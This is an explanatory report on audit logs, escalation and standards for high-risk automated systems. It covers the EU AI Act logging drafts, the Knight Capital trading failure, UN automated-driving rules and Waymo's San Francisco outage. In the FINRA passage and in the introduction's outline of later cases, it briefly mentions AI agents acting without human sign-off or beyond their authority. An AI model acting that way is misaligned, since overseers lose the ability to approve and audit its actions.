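# Audit Logging and Human Escalation Standards for High-Risk AI

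## What audit logs, human escalation and technical standards are

An audit log is a record of events that an organisation keeps so that someone else can later establish what a system did, when, and on whose authority. Escalation means handing a decision from a system to a named person or role, with the information needed to make it. Technical standards are documents that set out how to do things like logging and escalation, ideally precisely enough for an outsider to check that they have been followed. All three have become AI policy issues because AI systems now make decisions that cause people to lose money, health or legal rights. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires logging and human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk.

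An invented example shows the parts. An online retailer uses an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through software tools over several steps with little instruction per step, to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy and instructs the payment service, which accepts refunds of up to 5,000 dollars from it. The retailer's written policy is tighter: above 1,000 dollars, a shift supervisor has to approve. One afternoon a customer reports that a television arrived with a cracked screen, and the agent pays back the price. The audit log gains this entry:

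| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:07:22 UTC |
| Agent and version | Refund agent, release 4.2 |
| Input | Customer's message and photograph; order 88213, one television, 1,840 dollars |
| Action | Refund of 1,840 dollars to the original card, through the card payment service |
| Authority | Refund policy, rule 7: supervisor's approval above 1,000 dollars |
| Outcome | Payment service confirmed the refund |
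| Person involved | M. Okafor, shift supervisor, approved at 14:06:50 |

### What an audit log holds

Someone may need any of these rows months later. If the customer says the money never came, staff can start by checking the time and the outcome. If the finance department finds that the agent overpaid throughout March, engineers need the version to know which release to examine. The authority row records what the agent was allowed to do, which was less than it was able to do, since the payment service would have accepted 1,840 dollars without a supervisor's approval.

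Computer security has had a checklist for such records for years. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, which restates a control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists six things an audit record must establish: the type of event, when it happened, where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things associated with it. The refund entry covers all six, if the payment service named under "action" counts as the place. It also has two rows that are not on the checklist, input and authority. A conventional refund program applies fixed rules, so an investigator can work out why it paid by reading the code. An agent's decision depends on what it read at the time, so nobody can judge it without the message and the photograph.

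The retailer's developers also keep a debugging log. For the same refund, it might hold forty lines, recording that the first call to the payment service timed out and the second took 412 milliseconds. Its readers are the people who built the agent, and they can change its format or delete it when they like without wronging anyone. An audit log is for readers who were not there and may have reason to distrust the operator, such as a customer, an outside auditor or a court. It therefore has to cover ordinary refunds as well as failures, last as long as a dispute can arise, and resist alteration by the people whose conduct it documents. NIST's *audit log* glossary entry gives as one definition a record "providing documentary evidence of specific events". A debugging log does not have to provide such evidence.

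The same software can produce both debugging logs and audit logs. *Artificial intelligence*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), is the European edition of a draft international standard on AI system logging (ISO/IEC 24970). It lists debugging and auditing as separate purposes and allows one logging component to have different subcomponents for each. Problems arise when a company keeps only the debugging logs and doesn't realize it until a dispute.

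A second draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* of May 2026, specifically covers logging for the AI Act. It defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and a note adds that an expected change that does not occur also counts. This matters for escalation because a supervisor's failure to answer is then an event, and an investigator will want to find it in the log.

A log entry is the basic unit of a log and describes one event. No system records every event, so someone has to choose beforehand which ones to record. CEN's ISO/IEC draft bases this choice on risk, though according to its introduction nobody can fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The draft also notes that logging slows a system down and adds to its cost. Privacy is another reason to log less, because a retailer's logs may include, for example, a photograph of somebody's living room.

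Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning at a given time, and it depends on all the entries together. The television refund would leave at least five: the request, the policy lookup, the escalation, the approval and the payment. If these entries share no order number, or the clocks of the agent and the payment service differ by a minute, the approval may appear to come after the payment. A reader then cannot tell whether the refund was approved first or somebody added the approval later to cover for it. NIST's *audit trail* entry requires a record that lets someone reconstruct the sequence from inception to result. The AI Act version in CEN's European draft is more specific, requiring logs that let an authority or the provider verify that the system was running in conformity with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.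 The provider is the body that develops the system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

### When a person can act

Human oversight is any arrangement in which people approve an AI system's actions before they take effect, interrupt the system while it works, or review its actions afterwards.

The supervisor's decision about the television came before the payment. Engineers call this arrangement human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person must decide before the system's output takes effect. The retailer, though, enforces it only through a written policy that the agent is supposed to follow. An approval gate, which is a technical block, would be stronger. The payment service would reject any refund above 1,000 dollars that arrives without the supervisor's approval attached. Such a gate delays refunds and demands the supervisor's attention. A supervisor who faces three hundred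 requests in a shift will stop reading them closely, a decline known as approval fatigue, and past some point will sign them with little real review.

A person can interrupt a run of card refunds, but can't realistically interrupt a single one because it takes seconds. A supervisor who sees sixty refunds go to one card within an hour can switch the agent off. This depends on her watching, the switch working, and the agent having a safe state, in which it does no further harm. A refund agent can enter a safe state easily enough by stopping payments and queuing the requests.

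Review happens after the payment, so it can correct a wrong payment only if the retailer can get the money back. It catches errors that the other checks miss, especially refunds the agent wrongly refused, which a payment limit never flags. It depends entirely on the log, because no other evidence remains by then.

### The five parts of an escalation

An escalation needs a trigger, a recipient, the information supplied, a time limit and a default action if nobody answers. For the television, the trigger was an amount above 1,000 dollars. The recipient was the shift supervisor, a role that somebody holds whenever the agent is running. A shared mailbox that anyone might read would not be enough. The supervisor received the order, the photograph, the customer's earlier refunds and the payment the agent proposed, and she had fifteen minutes to answer. If she had not answered, the agent would have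 paid nothing, told the customer to expect a reply the next day, and passed the case to the next shift.

If nobody specifies what the system should do when a reviewer doesn't respond, the code still determines what happens. An agent that treats silence as consent removes the approval requirement at busy times, when it is most useful, and one that waits indefinitely leaves the customer to suffer the delay. Withholding payment is a tolerable default here because a day's delay does little damage. Doing nothing would be a poor default for a car on a motorway, where it is dangerous.

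CEN's ISO/IEC draft defines a related idea, "transfer of control", as a change in who controls a system. According to a note to the definition, the transfer does not entail any use of control. Likewise, at the retailer, an entry that reads "escalated to M. Okafor" shows only that a request was sent. A second entry with her answer and its time would show that somebody decided, but not that she opened the photograph.

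### What makes a system or an action high-risk

Under the AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category, and a system can fall into it in two ways. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated in October 2026, calls the first the product safety route. This route covers AI that is a product regulated by existing EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and the high-risk rules apply to these systems from 2 August 2028. The second route covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, to which the rules apply from 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives medical devices as an example of the product route, and biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, law enforcement and justice as examples of areas on the list. Retail refunds are not on it, so the refund agent would very probably fall outside the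 category, however much it can pay out.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises draft European Commission guidelines that classify a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose. Putting a person in the process does not change that purpose, so the system remains high-risk. Splitting the work among several agents does not remove high-risk status either, because the draft treats linked systems that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system.

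"High-risk" can also describe an individual action, based on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone can undo it, and how many people it affects. By this measure, the same agent can take both trivial and serious actions in one morning. Refunding 15 dollars to the card used for the purchase is trivial, but sending 5,000 dollars to a bank account that the customer supplied ten minutes ago is serious because the retailer may never recover the money. The number of people affected is harder to account for, since it often becomes apparent only when many decisions are viewed together. If a faulty update leads the agent to refuse 20-dollar refunds to 10,000 customers, it withholds 200,000 dollars in total, though no single decision comes near the supervisor's threshold.

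The Act itself connects the two senses, because its legal list is partly a judgement about outcomes, made in advance for whole classes of system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* sets out the Commission's power to add uses to Annex III. The criteria, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include how intense the harm is, whether it can affect multiple people, how far people depend on the outcome, and how easily someone can correct or reverse it. An adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

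CEN's European draft requires the provider to keep logs where a harm would be irreversible, until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft counts damage to property as harm only if it can lead to injury or to interference with fundamental rights, which a retailer's loss of 5,000 dollars normally would not. Companies that want records and approvals for actions that could cause such losses have to set their own thresholds or look to standards written for other purposes.

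### Who writes standards, and when they bind

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. A joint subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) prepared the ISO/IEC logging draft. CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC do the equivalent work in Europe, with members from 34 countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, was formed in 2021, and experts join it through their national bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical rules that computers use to exchange data over the internet. Anyone may submit a working document, called an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months and carries no endorsement. NIST is a US government agency that publishes guidance and security controls such as AU-3.

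ISO and CEN divide standards work under a 1991 agreement. For logging, the international text supplies the technical specification and the European text maps it to the AI Act, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026). In June 2026, the international text had reached its final draft and the European text was out for comment.

None of these texts is law when it is published, but the EU has a formal procedure for giving one legal effect. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, then checks it against the law. If it passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard that carries a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because a company that follows the standard counts as compliant unless the authorities can show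 otherwise. Companies may comply in another way, but they must then show that they comply.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the one AI standard that has been through the whole procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption of conformity extends to Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. The standard gives providers no such presumption for logging or oversight. The Commission had asked for the full set of standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but the European Parliament briefing records that CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. The other standards were still in development in October 2026.

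The procedure gives considerable influence to committees that few people can observe. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the matter with the Commission. Standards bodies also charge people to read the complete logging drafts.

Governments can also order their own institutions to follow a standard. Tarleton State University, a public university in Texas, lists 20 January 2023 as the date by which the state's Department of Information Resources required AU-3. A customer can also write a standard into a contract, which binds the supplier without legislation.

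The cases below begin with automated trading, automated cars and insurance claim reviews, where failures and lawsuits tested records and human control before AI agents were common. Later ones cover the AI Act's logging and oversight rules, agents that acted without approval, and draft internet standards for agents much like the retailer's.

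## Knight Capital in 2012 and the record and stop rules for automated trading

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital Americas, a US firm that traded shares for customers and on its own account, sent large numbers of unintended orders to the stock market. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than 460 million dollars. The software was an ordinary order router rather than AI, but its failure is unusually well documented. The firm's systems had recorded a warning about the fault nearly an hour and a half before trading began.

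*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. In its announcement, the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

### A server that nobody updated

Knight's router, SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent one or more "child" orders to trading venues to fill each one. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for retail orders that day, and Knight had written new code to take part. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on.

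Power Peg used to count the shares traded for each parent order and stop when the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still stopped. From 27 July 2012 Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and none did.

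When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that they were filled but did not send this information to SMARS. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with 3.5 billion dollars of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks and a short position of 3.15 billion dollars in the other 74, where it had sold shares it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

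### Ninety-seven emails

Knight had also received orders for trading before the market opened. At about 8:01 a.m., as SMARS processed these orders, an internal system began sending a group of Knight staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them by the 9:30 opening. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them on arrival. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

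The emails were quite good log entries. They recorded a time, a system and an error, and investigators could still find them later. But they lacked most of what an escalation needs. They went to a group, and no single person had the job of answering. No procedure required a response, so silence could mean that somebody had looked and found nothing wrong, or that nobody had looked. Nothing connected the error to the router, so trading would start at 9:30 if nobody responded. The wording may not have helped either, because a reader could easily take "Power Peg disabled" as good news about a function the firm had abandoned nine years earlier.

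The SEC concluded that a procedure for feeding these messages into Knight's monitoring "could have prevented" the events of that day. That seems possible but not certain, because someone would have had to trace a cryptic error to a missed server in under an hour and a half. A rule that kept SMARS offline until a designated person had cleared the error would have required much less insight.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in an internal account that held, among other things, trades the system could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, so a viewer had to know the figure already. The screen also generated no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and lagged when volumes were high. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could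 not quickly tell where the new positions came from. Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group but none for SMARS.

The firm's technology team then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers too and made the losses grow faster for a while. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

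A reliable record of which code each server ran might have prevented that mistake. A list of completed installations would not have shown the gap directly, because the relevant "event", as CEN's draft for the AI Act uses the term, was an installation that never happened.

### The market access rule

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which was already in force when Knight broke it. The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that give customers that access. Their controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, and orders that look wrong because of their price, their size or their duplication of other orders. Knight's monitoring screen could not meet this requirement because it showed positions only after the trades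 had happened.

The rule also requires a firm to keep a written description of its controls in its books and records, review their effectiveness at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

Rule 15c3-5 requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls, and leaves the numbers to the firm. This lets one rule cover very different brokers, but it also let Knight conclude that it complied. In its assessment, Knight largely listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate a control or just to confirm that it existed. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC held that this was not the same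 as certifying that the controls complied.

Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### EU limits, alerts and the kill function

The EU's rules under MiFID II, its main directive on investment firms and trading venues, are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets technical standards for firms that trade by algorithm and has applied since January 2018.

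Before an order reaches a venue, the firm's systems must check it against price limits, a maximum value and a maximum volume, and must cap the number of messages sent. Firms also need a throttle on repeated execution that automatically switches the system off after a set number of repetitions and keeps it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The throttle would probably have caught Power Peg, though the regulation lets each firm choose the number of repetitions. It also reverses Knight's default, because trading stays off if nobody responds. A firm may send a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated individual has authorised it.

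During trading, both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor it in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, but the regulation requires people to act only "as soon as possible". Knight's router averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so an alert that met the deadline could still have arrived after some 7,000 trades. Monitoring can therefore limit a loss, but preventing one depends on the checks made before each order.

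The best-known requirement is the kill function. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue it is connected to. The regulation also requires the firm to know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel orders selectively. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to reach somebody who does.

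The kill function cannot reverse completed trades, so using it at the end of the 45 minutes would have left Knight with all of its unwanted positions. Cancelling orders also does not stop a faulty router from sending new ones. To stop the new orders, a firm has to shut down the algorithm itself, and the regulation requires separate arrangements for doing so.

The regulation's record-keeping duties cover both orders and software:

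- Firms that use high-frequency techniques must record every order immediately after submitting it and keep the record for five years. The required fields include the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision.
- For each material change to trading software, a firm must be able to determine when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. A designated person has to review the change beforehand.
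- Firms must reconcile their trading logs with information from venues, brokers and others, in real time where those parties supply it in real time.

The last duty matters most for an audit log because a firm can alter its own log but would have trouble altering the exchange's copy to match.

### Why clocks matter

Comparing logs from two organisations works only if their clocks agree. Suppose firm A receives a large order from a client, and firm B buys the same share at almost the same moment. A regulator suspects that someone leaked the order to B. Firm A's log shows the order arriving 400 microseconds (millionths of a second) after 10:00, and B's log shows its purchase 150 microseconds later.

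If each clock can be wrong by 100 microseconds, A's order may really have arrived at 500 and B may have bought at 450. In that case B bought first, and the order's arrival at A cannot have prompted the purchase. The logs therefore cannot establish which event came first. A logged gap of 250 microseconds would have been enough, because the two clocks' errors can add up to at most 200.

Since 2 March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) on market data and clocks has set new EU limits on how far each clock may differ from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference time. The first three columns below come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025). The last column is twice the tolerance, which is the gap needed to order two events of the same type, before any allowance for rounding.

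| Activity | Largest permitted error | Precision of timestamps | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading by a venue's members | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds or finer | Over 200 microseconds |
| Trading venues that take over 1 millisecond to process a message | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond or finer | Over 2 milliseconds |
| Voice trading, quotes that need a human response, negotiated trades | 1 second | 1 second or finer | Over 2 seconds |

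The clock tolerance is loose for manual trading because a tighter one would add cost without improving the record. Traders agree a deal some time before anyone enters it in the system, so a more accurate clock would only make the time of entry more precise.

Even if two firms' clocks are accurate, their timestamps are not comparable when one firm stamps an order on arrival and the other stamps it after processing. The European Commission therefore requires trading venues and their members to identify the exact point at which their systems apply the timestamp, show that this point stays the same, and review the arrangement every year. AI agents' records will need similar care when an agent and the service it calls belong to different companies.

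### What regulators have added for AI

On 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published non-binding guidance for national supervisors. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* first states that the rules on algorithmic trading apply if a computer set an order's timing, price, quantity or any other parameter, even if a trader approved the order. A firm that has traders approve each order therefore still needs the limits, alerts and records.

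Machine learning makes it harder to say when a system has changed. ESMA says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining a model, and warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody tested. Firms must also be able to suspend a purchased algorithm without the supplier's consent.

The briefing also gives some evidence of how well the older rules work. The regulation had applied for six years when ESMA and the national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls, following a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had the controls, but they implemented and governed them in different ways that were "not always robust".

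The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US broker-dealers, published its annual oversight report on 9 December 2025. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), this was the first edition to discuss the risks of AI agents. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* lists the risks that agents may act without human sign-off, exceed their intended authority or be hard to audit.

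For generative AI in general, FINRA points firms towards ongoing monitoring. Goodwin's *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI* (2026) lists logging prompts and outputs, tracking model versions and "human-in-the-loop validation" as examples. Knight's engineers could have used a record of software versions. Because human validation is listed under monitoring, it is unclear whether a person must check an output before it takes effect or may do so later, which matters a great deal for an agent that places orders. Rule 15c3-5 partly fills this gap by requiring a broker's pre-trade controls to catch erroneous orders, whether they come from a trader, a router or an AI agent.

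### When a stop does damage

Automatic stops can disturb a market. If a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell suddenly withdraws, everyone else has fewer parties to trade with and prices can jump. A firm that stops halfway through a pair of offsetting trades is left exposed to price changes that the second trade would have offset. Worse, if many firms choose similar thresholds, a sharp fall in prices could trigger their stops together and deepen the fall.

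The EU regulation requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, to have a plan for managing the orders and positions left over, and to review and test these arrangements every year. Putting a trading system into a safe state is more complicated than it is for the refund agent, because open positions keep gaining or losing value after the orders stop.

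The objection is weak in Knight's case because the router's own orders caused the disturbance. Disconnecting only the router, SMARS, would still have taken far less out of the market than disconnecting the whole firm, since Knight handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares and SMARS about 1 percent or more. The objection is stronger when a loss limit halts a system that is working properly in a falling market. A firm could reduce the harm in that case by blocking only orders that add to its positions, so that it can still trade out of them. Knight is a single case, however, and does not show how often mistaken stops do harm.

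The consequences of a halt also depend on its timing. Holding SMARS back at 8:01, when the first email arrived, would mostly have delayed some customers' orders. A halt at 9:35 would have left Knight with more than 400,000 trades to unwind, assuming the router's average rate.

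## Automated cars: event recorders, handover requests and remote helpers

A car at 130 kilometres an hour travels 36 metres every second, so a driver who must take over from its software has far less time than Knight Capital's staff had. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers this handover for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. It contains both an escalation duty and a logging duty. Countries that apply the regulation approve a car model only if its maker shows that the model complies. The United Nations treaty register gives 22 January 2021 as the regulation's start date and lists 57 parties.

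The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h. The January 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes to reach a safer stopping place. Drivers may use the systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. While the system drives, the person behind the wheel may watch a film on the dashboard screen if national law allows it.

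### How the car hands control to the driver

The regulation calls a handover request a "transition demand". Before a motorway exit, the car must make the demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. For unexpected events, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must make the demand as soon as it detects them. A fault that keeps the system from meeting the regulation also triggers an immediate demand.

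Other triggers concern the driver, such as an unbuckled seat belt or a seat left empty for more than a second. The car also has to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, using at least two signs such as blinking and deliberate head movements. If it has not detected two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and at most 15 seconds later it makes a transition demand. Unlike Knight's email system, a lane keeping system has to check throughout the journey that its recipient can respond, even before there is anything to escalate.

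The driver cannot activate the system unless its data recorder works. A recorder failure on the road must also trigger a handover to the driver.

After the demand, the regulation sets this timetable:

| Time after the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| At once | Shows a visual signal, with a sound, a vibration or both; displays an instruction to take the wheel; suspends films and other non-driving uses of its screens; keeps driving |
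| Within 4 seconds | Intensifies the warning, which must now include a signal the driver can feel, and keeps it up until the demand ends |
| After 10 seconds or more | If the driver has not responded, switches on the hazard lights and starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" |
| End of the manoeuvre | Stands still with its hazard lights on; the system switches off and stays off until someone restarts the engine |

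A minimum risk manoeuvre brings the car to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At a steady 130 km/h, the car would travel 361 metres in the ten seconds before it starts to brake and another 163 metres while braking. It would therefore stop about 19 seconds and just over half a kilometre after the demand. At 60 km/h, the totals are about 14 seconds and 200 metres. The ten-second wait is a minimum, and the regulation sets no general maximum.

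After a severe fault, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately, without waiting for the driver. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve by itself, and it may suppress driver input that would cause a crash. The regulation thus reserves escalation for decisions that a person has time to make.

To answer a handover request, the driver must have control of the steering, so pressing a button is not enough. When the driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the car must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors. The retailer's approval process does not check whether its supervisor is attentive.

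Stopping by default when nobody answers a handover request carries some risk. The car must choose the stopping place that reduces risk most in the circumstances, but a system that cannot change lanes will stop in its current lane, where another vehicle may hit it from behind.

### What the recorder keeps

Every car with such a system must carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which exists to show how the system and the driver interacted. It must record at least:

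- activation of the system, and deactivation with the reason, such as the driver steering or braking
- each transition demand, with one of eight reasons
- any reduction or suppression of the driver's input
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, and the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre
- a detected collision, and any signal that triggers the car's separate crash recorder
- a severe failure of the lane keeping system or the vehicle
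- lane changes and deliberate crossings of a lane marking to pass an obstacle, though the car mostly needs to keep these only if they happened shortly before something more serious, such as a collision

Each entry holds the type of event, the reason (if any), the date, and the time in hours, minutes and seconds, accurate to within one second. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version that was running.

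The entries for an invented journey might look like this:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 17:20:41 | Activation | |
| 17:42:08 | Transition demand | Unplanned event |
| 17:42:18 | Minimum risk manoeuvre | |
| 17:42:21 | Deactivation | Override by steering |

An insurer could learn from this record that the system was active until 17:42:21 and that the driver took over about 13 seconds after the demand, when the car had already begun its manoeuvre. The record does not identify the "unplanned event", which could have been fog or a ladder in the road. The required data do not include speed, position, camera images or where the driver was looking. They also omit when the warning intensified, so the insurer cannot check whether the car met the four-second deadline. The ten-second minimum is hard to verify too, because the timestamps hold only whole seconds and ten seconds in the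 log could mean anything from just over nine to just under eleven.

The manufacturer has to document the recorder's storage capacity, which the regulation does not set. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. A footnote gives a figure under consideration, 2,500 timestamps for six months of use, or about 14 a day. Six months may be too short for a dispute that reaches court a year after a crash. National and regional law governs access to the data.

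The entries must survive a severe crash, and investigators must be able to read them through the car's standard diagnostic port even if the main power supply has failed. The regulation also requires protection against manipulation but leaves the method to the manufacturer. That choice is sensitive because the log may be needed to determine whether the driver or the manufacturer's software was at fault.

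### How a crash recorder differs

Many cars also carry an event data recorder (EDR), which stores measurements of the car's motion around a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, one UN group has worked on both devices, and separate regulations cover EDRs in cars and in heavy vehicles. The group's task, as quoted by Doherty (2021), is to collect data that can establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the automated system and the driver, and neither recorder can do all of this alone.

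An EDR takes repeated measurements, including yaw rate, the speed at which a car turns about its vertical axis. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would raise the recording frequency for yaw rate from twice to ten times a second. A DSSAD records only that something happened and when. The EDR can therefore help to show that the car was spinning, and the DSSAD can show whether the software was driving. A DSSAD also covers near misses, because it records an emergency manoeuvre even if the car hits nothing.

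Under Regulation No. 157, an investigator who downloads data from the event data recorder (EDR) must also be able to get the events and reasons logged by the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) in at least the last 30 seconds before the EDR was triggered. If the DSSAD logged nothing in those 30 seconds, the download must include at least the latest activation or deactivation. Where privacy law requires it, the download replaces the date and time with the interval between each event and the trigger, which lets investigators reconstruct the sequence without identifying the car or its owner.

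### The 2026 regulation for fully automated driving

Regulation No. 157 is written for vehicles with somebody in the driver's seat. In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted a broader framework, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185, which is part of that framework, will work through vehicle approvals as No. 157 does. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

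The new rules depend less on fixed tests. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. This approach can cover many kinds of vehicle, but outsiders will find a safety case harder to check than a ten-second limit.

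*The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, says the framework covers both systems that need a "fallback user" to take over on request and systems that do not. If a fallback user fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe state much like the end of a minimum risk manoeuvre. Governments are still discussing the details. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed requiring the same response when there is too little time for a handover.

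The recording rules go further than those in No. 157. Guidance from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists time-stamped events such as activation, deactivation and leaving the conditions the system was designed for. In the same month, experts agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs, *Correction to the DSSAD annex in the draft UNR submission*, 2026). An insurer could use these images to check whether there was fog or a ladder. The forum amended the recording specifications again before the June vote, so the final details may differ.

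CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that retaining too much data would raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle design. Fourteen seconds of images seems modest for a collision, but the cost would grow if minor events also triggered recording or if every car had to upload its images.

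The framework is vaguer about help from outside the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* describes a proposal to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention separately in the next version. According to the proposal, the text of No. 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination". These distinctions matter most for driverless taxis, which have nobody in the driver's seat to ask for help.

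### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, employs remote workers who answer questions from its cars. The UK's national standards body, BSI (2023), calls this work remote assistance and defines it as information or advice from beyond the line of sight. The definition excludes driving the car and any immediate safety-critical intervention. For example, a remote worker can tell a car that a junction looks clear, but the car drives itself across.

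On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports the company's explanation that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns, but occasionally ask a remote worker for a confirmation check. Waymo said the checks dated from its early deployment. At a single dark light, such a check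 would add little more than a short wait. But the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage produced a "concentrated spike" in requests, with slow answers adding to the congestion.

Communication between the city and Waymo also broke down. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) gives a timeline. At 4 p.m., Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana wrote that all the locations Lurie had reported were clear. They had been clear since before 7 p.m., but Lurie had not received the message.

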